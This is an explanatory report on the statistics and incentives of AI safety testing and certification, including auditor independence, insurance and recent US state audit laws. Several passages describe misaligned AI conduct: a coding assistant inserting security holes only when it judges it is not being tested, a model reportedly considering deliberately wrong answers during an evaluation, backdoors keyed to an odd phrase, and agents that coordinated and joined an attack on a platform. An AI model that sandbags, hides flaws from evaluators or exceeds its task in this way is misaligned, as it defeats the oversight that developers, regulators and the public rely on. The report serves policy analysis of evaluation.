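All these calculations assume that the system's behaviour does not depend on the purpose of the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* drops that assumption in an example about a coding assistant. The assistant has a 50% chance of being *misaligned*, which here means that it would prefer to put security holes into the code it writes. The developer runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant if none reveals a hole, and then uses it 10,000 times.

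If an assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned before testing, and a misaligned assistant would sabotage a fixed 1% of tasks, passing all the tests reduces that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise tests and cares only about what happens after release, it will behave well until then and always pass, so the chance stays at 50%.

An assistant that cannot recognise tests but acts strategically falls between these cases. Its best plan is to sabotage about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing and leaves about ten security holes after release. A clean record reduces the chance of misalignment to 27%, which is much less reassuring than 1 in 20,000. The tests still help, because they catch most such assistants and force the rest to behave well nearly all the time.

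More tests may not help if the assistant can sometimes be sure that it is in real use, because it can behave well whenever it is in doubt. If unmistakable signs of real use are common enough in deployment, waiting for them is the assistant's best plan, and a million tests would reveal no more than a thousand. If telltale signs instead appear mainly in tests, their absence suggests real use, so the assistant takes more risks and evaluators can catch it.

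Planted flaws do not solve this problem. A model trained to misbehave in response to an odd phrase will probably do so whether or not it recognises a test. Evaluators might find that flaw half the time but never find an ability that the model hides from them. The principal would then measure a detection probability of 50% and calculate that five clean reports had cut the risk from 20% to 0.78%, when it was still 20%. Kaur makes the same point about reference models, which testers use to measure how often a procedure finds a capability they know is there.

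The principal could instead plant a flaw that the model conceals whenever it suspects a test. That would be a better measurement, but only of the kind of concealment she knew how to build. If she cannot rule out that the model recognises tests, she has to allow for a share of flaws that no evaluator will find. That share, like the chance that all the evaluators idle, must be below about 4% to meet a 1% standard. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* reports that Claude 3.7 recognised a test and considered giving deliberately wrong answers before it gave the right ones. A principal certifying a more capable model would struggle to defend a figure below 4% on test results alone.

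### Can anyone certify a system that keeps changing?

Some critics conclude that governments should not certify AI systems at all. In *Certified Uncertain*, a September 2026 essay for the Committee for Justice, a US advocacy group, Depp argues that no finite test can show how an evolving system will behave with every user, tool and prompt. His main example is a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Outside investigators spent six days on site and still reached only preliminary conclusions. Depp wants developers to be able to release systems without a licence and to keep testing and correcting them for as long as they are in use.

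The opposing proposal is approval regulation, under which a developer may not sell a system until a regulator has accepted evidence of its safety. *Certified Safe* (2024) bases its version on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. While a large model is in training, the regulator draws up a list of requirements, called the certification basis, and the developer plans an experiment for each one. If the finished model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a document stating how the developer may deploy the model and what safety measures must continue afterwards.

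*Certified Safe* opens with the case of an American company that in 1937 sold a liquid medicine after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. One simple toxicity test would have been enough to save lives, because every bottle held the same liquid, which was as poisonous in a laboratory as in a patient. AI systems often don't meet those conditions. According to the paper, major obstacles include the difficulty of writing a complete list of requirements and of designing reliable experiments for each one.

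Depp's argument holds against a certificate that simply calls a system safe, but not against one that names a kind of flaw, states the probability that such a flaw remains and the assumptions behind that estimate, and covers one version for a limited time. He accepts this for medicines, writing that drug approval manages uncertainty without removing it. The continuous assurance he prefers also consists of repeated finite tests, and anyone who acts on them has to decide what the latest results support.

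His other objections still hold. Customers and juries may mistake a limited certificate for a government guarantee. Large companies can afford the tests more easily than small ones, and may welcome rules that keep competitors out. The statistics of testing cannot settle whether a developer should need a certificate before release, because that decision depends on these drawbacks as well as on evidence. *Certified Safe* asks for requirements that "guarantee deployment readiness", which is more than any of the results above can support. Its limits on deployment and its duties after release are easier to defend.

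### What the certificate should state

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, for example that they have considered every important threat and drawn out the model's full abilities. They think that many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified well, and that regulators should require development to halt when the justification is inadequate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) sets out broader duties to substantiate a claim, limit reliance on it to what the evidence supports, and let others challenge and correct it. It makes developers responsible for evidence about what a system can do, and deployers responsible for showing that the evidence applies to their use.

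A certificate for the running example could put these ideas into a few sentences:

> Five evaluators searched version 4.1 of this system, with the safeguards and tools listed here, for prompts that get round its refusal to help with biological weapons. They found none. If the chance of such a flaw was 20% before testing, and each evaluator had an independent 50% chance of finding it, the chance that one remains is 0.8%. We assume the system does not recognise tests. This certificate expires after two updates or six months, and we will withdraw it if anyone demonstrates such a flaw.

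The numbers in the third sentence need their own evidence because the conclusion is sensitive to them. Five clean reports meet the 1% standard only if the detection probability is at least 47%. If the detection probability is 40%, the remaining risk is 1.9%. If it is 50% but the prior chance of a flaw was 40%, the risk is 2.0%. A careful principal would publish the range she thinks plausible and certify only if the standard holds across it, which in practice means buying more than five searches.

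The gap between the remaining risk and the standard determines when the certificate expires. Suppose each update has a 0.1% chance of adding a flaw of the kind the certificate covers. The risk starts at 0.78%, reaches 0.97% after two updates and passes the 1% standard with the third. A sixth clean report at the start would lower the risk to 0.39% and let the certificate last for six updates. A time limit is useful even if the developer changes nothing, because attackers invent techniques that the evaluators could not have tried.

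The power to revoke a certificate matters as much as its expiry date. An attacker can wait to act until the certificate is issued and observation ends. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that an irrevocable certificate cannot limit what such an attacker then does, while continued monitoring with the power to revoke can.

After the third update, the chance of a flaw is 1.07%. One more clean report would reduce it to 0.54%, enough to renew the certificate for another four updates. The search costs $10,000 in effort and saves about $10,700 on average, so it is barely worth buying. A bounty for a real flaw would have to be about $1.9 million to make an evaluator search diligently. A $20,000 bonus for finding a planted flaw would still be enough, provided that the system doesn't hide its real flaws from evaluators.

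## Who should hire the evaluators?

In the running example, the principal bears the whole $2 million loss if a flawed system reaches the public, so she wants evaluators to find flaws. A developer that hires its own evaluators may bear only part of that loss, and it also pays for the delay when they find a flaw.

Suppose repairing a flaw delays the release, which costs the developer $500,000. If the developer would bear 20% of the $2 million loss, each flaw found would save it $400,000 but cost it $500,000, so it would refuse even a free search. It must bear at least 30% of the loss for the first search to be worth $10,000 to it, and at least 90% for the fifth. All five searches are worth buying when everyone's losses are counted, including the cost of the delay.

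### Choosing the evaluator and setting the terms

A developer can get leniency from an evaluator without asking for it. Suppose an evaluator expects $200,000 in future profits from a client but will lose the client by reporting a flaw. Those profits work like a payment for a clean report, so the first bounty has to rise by the same amount, from $100,000 to $300,000. If the contract pays only a flat fee, an evaluator who happens to find a flaw loses $200,000 by reporting it. Tech Policy Press notes that many of the organisations that assess AI systems are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

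The developer can also choose evaluators who are bad at the job. Suppose the available firms have detection probabilities between 10% and 50%, with an average of 30%. A regulator who assumes the average will think five clean reports leave a 4.0% chance of a flaw. If the developer picked five firms that each have a 10% detection probability, the chance is 12.9%.

Even evaluators who take no money from a developer need its permission to test an unreleased system. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers now get days instead of weeks before a release. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limits prevent large or thorough evaluations. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good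 side". He attributes the short testing windows and limited access to this dependence.

If the chance of finding an existing flaw is proportional to search time, cutting a two-week search to three days lowers that chance from 50% to about 11%. A clean report then reduces the probability of a flaw only from 20% to 18.2%. A larger bounty would not help, because the evaluator already uses all the available time. More evaluators would help less than usual if they had to share a limited connection.

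Thorough tests can also cost far more than the $10,000 in the example. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity test would require him to buy information about unpublished software vulnerabilities, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. If a search in the running example needed one that cost $100,000, the first bounty would have to be $1.1 million. A developer that wanted a weak test could decline to fund a strong one.

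### The case for licensed private certifiers

Many people who know about these conflicts still want developers to hire private certifiers licensed by the government. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a 2026 AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, describes and criticises the main proposals. The state would set safety outcomes and license *independent verification organisations*, which would compete to certify developers against those outcomes. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls her version "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, a policy analyst, compares his to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

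Supporters of private certification argue that legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that rules fixed in advance cannot keep up with the technology. Private certifiers work closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve their methods. A government agency could also struggle to hire enough specialists to test every system before its launch.

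AI Frontiers accepts much of this but objects that developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, which would give the certifiers a financial reason to be lenient. Supporters can answer that the government may withdraw a lenient certifier's licence. Whether this threat deters leniency depends on how much the licence is worth and how often anyone discovers a missed flaw.

The flat-fee evaluator in the earlier example would lose $200,000 in future profits by reporting a flaw. Diligence costs it $10,000 in effort and, with a 10% chance of finding a flaw, $20,000 in expected lost business. Diligence also lowers the chance of missing a flaw from 20% to 10%. If one missed flaw in ten comes to light and the evaluator then loses its licence, diligence lowers the chance of that loss by one percentage point. The licence therefore has to be worth $3 million, the future profits from fifteen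 such clients, to make the evaluator work.

Competition can weaken the threat of losing a licence by reducing evaluators' profits. If each client is worth only $20,000 to an evaluator, it needs 60 clients to make the licence valuable enough for the threat to work. Far fewer than 60 developers build the most powerful systems. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* estimates that the new Illinois law, which applies to the largest of these developers, probably covers only a handful. An accounting firm with many other clients would have more to lose, provided that a scandal in its AI work drove those clients away too.

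Fathom had set out its own case before the essay appeared. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Fathom makes independence from the company that sells the system the central requirement for anyone who assesses it. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom welcomes a framework that the AI developer Anthropic published in June 2026, which combines licensing with pooled funding for evaluators. Pooled funding, unlike licensing alone, would answer much of the essay's objection, because an evaluator would no longer depend on one developer for income.

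### Paying regulators who deter unsafe conduct

A government that pays the certifiers itself still has to decide what to pay them for. *Both eyes open* models this choice for private regulators who oversee AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection, which costs it 1 unit of profit and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A regulator that does not invest breaks even and catches nobody. Companies see this decision before they choose between developing safely and cutting corners to finish sooner, but the government cannot tell which regulators have invested.

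The model compares a bounty for catching unsafe companies with a *vigilant incentive*, a payment that every regulator receives but loses if it fails to catch unsafe conduct. The table shows a regulator's average profit under each payment when it is set at 1.2 units, as in the paper's main simulations.

| How companies behave | Bounty, regulator invests | Bounty, does not invest | Vigilant incentive, regulator invests | Vigilant incentive, does not invest |
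| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator has invested | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows the problem with bounties described earlier. Good detection deters the companies, so the regulator has nobody to catch and never collects the bounty, however large it is. Under the vigilant incentive, the regulator earns 0.2 if it invests and nothing if it does not.

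The bounty also fails in the middle row, but only because it is too small. The regulator earns an average of 0.72 units in bounties, which does not cover an investment of 1. A bounty above 1.67 units would cover the investment for as long as companies stayed unsafe, so where misconduct was common, it could help reduce it. Once companies responded by behaving safely, the regulator would lose this income.

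Vigilant incentives can fail too. If companies are safe whatever the regulator does, the regulator earns 1.2 units for doing nothing. In the simulations, 50 regulators and 50 companies tend to copy whichever of their peers do best. Regulators sometimes become complacent after a safe period, and unsafe conduct then returns. Where the danger is small, good detection can also make companies move more slowly than society would prefer. A detection rate of about 60% gave the best balance in the paper's main setting.

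The vigilant incentive also requires the government to find out what regulators have missed. The calculation assumes the government always does, in which case any payment above 1 unit makes investment worthwhile. If the government found out only one time in ten, the payment would have to exceed 10 units. *Both eyes open* therefore presents regulatory markets as a supplement to the government's own monitoring, not a replacement for it.

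These results seem to contradict the case for paying evaluators a bounty because the two models differ in what a developer can still change. In the running example, the evaluator's diligence does not affect the chance that a flaw exists, which fits a single search of a finished system. The companies in *Both eyes open* adjust their conduct to the regulator they face, as a developer might over several years with the same auditor.

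Suppose the developer in the running example takes enough care to prevent every flaw if it knows that its evaluator is diligent, and otherwise builds a system with a 20% chance of a flaw. A diligent evaluator then never finds a flaw, so no bounty is large enough to motivate diligence, but a fee that the evaluator loses if a missed flaw surfaces can. If every flaw surfaces, an idle evaluator would lose the fee 20% of the time, and $50,000 is enough. If only one flaw in ten surfaces, the fee must be $500,000. A diligent evaluator always collects the fee, so at least $40,000 of it is rent.

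A bonus for finding a planted flaw would still cost only $10,000 on average, but somebody other than the developer has to plant the flaw. Otherwise, a developer that wanted a lenient evaluator to look diligent could tell the evaluator where to find it.

### How deep an audit goes

Even an honest, hard-working auditor may see only what the developer chooses to show. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ largely in how much auditors have to take on trust.

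| Level | What auditors can examine | How soon it is possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | Now, as the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
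| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 audit could find a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. It would be much less likely to reveal that the developer had withheld an embarrassing internal test or was running a more dangerous model inside the company. An AAL-2 audit is more likely to reveal these things because the auditors look at the whole organisation, but no audit now available can rule out serious deception by the company that hired the auditors.

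Deeper access can include the inner workings of models, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. An accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic in-depth reviews, further reviews after a major release or incident, and continuous automated monitoring in between.

They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and AI companies. They call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on income from the companies they audit. A further body, modelled on the one that oversees US financial auditors, would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

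Some of the groups promoting these arrangements have financial ties to one another. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Brundage's audit institute, AVERI, had raised $7.5 million from funders including Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company. AVERI has also accepted donations from current and former employees of leading AI companies, though not from executives.

### The rules in Illinois, California and Connecticut

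Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the most computationally demanding models must hire an independent party to audit them every year.

The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. The developer must explain in the framework how outside parties evaluate catastrophic risks, so the auditor can find out if the developer skipped tests it had promised. But the developer writes the framework, so a clean audit may show only that it kept modest promises. In the running example, the auditor checks that the searches took place but does not have to search for a flaw.

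National Law Review says the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the full audit reports, while the public sees redacted summaries. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* describes the reports sent to the state as summarised and redacted too. This difference matters because a state official could use the full report to check how carefully the auditor had worked, but probably could not do so with a summary.

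CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the state House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. The maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, which is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest developer that has to hire an auditor.

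California's Senate Bill 813 requires less of developers. AI Frontiers counted it as a failure, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much-amended version on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. A state agency has to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft, names Fathom as the bill's sponsor and reports that technology trade associations opposed it.

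The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, directs the agency to consider how these organisations manage conflicts of interest. The organisations may charge a market rate to the company they assess, but may not accept pay that depends on the results. This rule is sensible when the developer pays, since a developer might otherwise pay extra for clean reports. But it also rules out a bounty for a verified flaw, and probably a bonus for finding a planted one. It does not affect the $200,000 in future business. The agency would have to rely mostly on inspecting the evaluators' work and on its power to end their designation.

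Earlier versions of the bill offered developers much more for a certificate. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes one that gave them civil immunity for harm caused by a certified system. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a version of the bill would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the law as signed, a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as conclusive.

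The weaker reward is probably safer, because a developer that still faces lawsuits after certification keeps some financial reason to want the flaw found. In the running example, a developer needs to bear at least 30% of the loss before it wants even one diligent search. Immunity would cut its share to zero, so it would want the certificate but have no financial reason to want the flaw found.

Newsom's other new audit law, Assembly Bill 1405, regulates the auditors (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must join a public register. Auditors must keep their supporting documents for ten years and may not audit their own work. People can report misconduct to the state, which can remove an auditor from the register.

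Nobody who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous twelve months may take part in the audit. An earlier draft of the law also barred auditors from taking a job there for twelve months afterwards. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company later still has a reason to please it.

The report must list important gaps in the information and access the auditor received, so it would have to mention a three-day testing window if that left a material gap. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited company, so a customer or insurer may see a certificate without learning about the gap.

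| Measure | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Who receives the findings | What a clean report earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The state, with a redacted summary for the public | Compliance with a legal duty |
| California SB 813 | A developer that volunteers, from organisations the state designates | Whoever the contract names | Evidence that a court may consider |
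| California AB 1405 | Whoever commissions the audit, from the state's register | The audited company | Nothing beyond what other laws provide |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer, from organisations with a licence | Federal overseers | Compliance with a legal duty |

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, in July 2026. According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut has gone further than other states towards licensed certifiers. Its pilot programme allows the consumer-protection department to approve up to five organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. As in the other schemes, the developer would typically choose and pay the certifier. Having at most five to choose from would make it harder for a developer to find a weak certifier, but each certifier would also have few other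 clients to rely on if it lost one.

In its June 2026 framework, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic proposes that evaluators should have no financial interest in the developer, see its unredacted risk report and publish their own review of it. They should also generally be free to publish their concerns, including complaints about how the developer treated them, as long as they protect confidential information. An evaluator who got three days of testing could then say so publicly, though the developer might not invite that evaluator back.

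### Letting someone else hire them

Developers can pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Each developer could contribute to a common fund, and a regulator could assign evaluators and decide whether to use them again. An evaluator who reported a flaw would then lose no future business, so the first bounty would fall from $300,000 back to $100,000. The regulator would also need to set how long and how deeply evaluators can access the system, because otherwise the developer could still reward friendly evaluators with more time.

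Evaluators may need access well before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues in a post quoted by Axios that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. Evaluators who arrive just before release would be too late to prevent that. But putting them inside the company earlier makes them depend more on its cooperation, unless the law guarantees their access.

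AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges the danger loses its own money. Another article from the Institute for Law & AI uses house fires to illustrate the case for insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but its owner has little reason to consider that benefit. A company that insures the whole street gains when any house is protected, so it has a stronger reason than any one owner to encourage precautions.

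An insurer that covers the full $2 million loss is in the same position as the principal in the running example, so it would keep hiring evaluators until it had five clean reports. If the policy covered only $500,000, the insurer would stop after three, with a 3.0% chance of a flaw remaining.

Insurance can also make the developer willing to give evaluators access. Without any search, the insurer expects to pay $400,000 in claims. With up to five searches, it expects to spend about $56,400 on claims and evaluators together. If premiums just cover these costs, allowing the searches saves the developer about $343,600 in premiums. The searches also cause delays that cost the developer $96,900 on average, so its net saving is about $246,700.

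Insurers would first have to be able to judge the risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such claims. A 2026 Fortune commentary supporting the FRONTIER Act argues that independent verification has to come first, because insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risks. An insurer could hire evaluators itself, but the developer would have to give them access.

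The developer might prefer to pay a higher premium and keep the insurer's evaluators out. If victims could trace only one loss in ten to the system, insurance without any search would cost $40,000. A single search would save the developer at most that amount in premiums but cost it an average of $50,000 in delays, so the developer would refuse to allow one. A law that required insurance would therefore also have to require developers to admit the insurer's evaluators.
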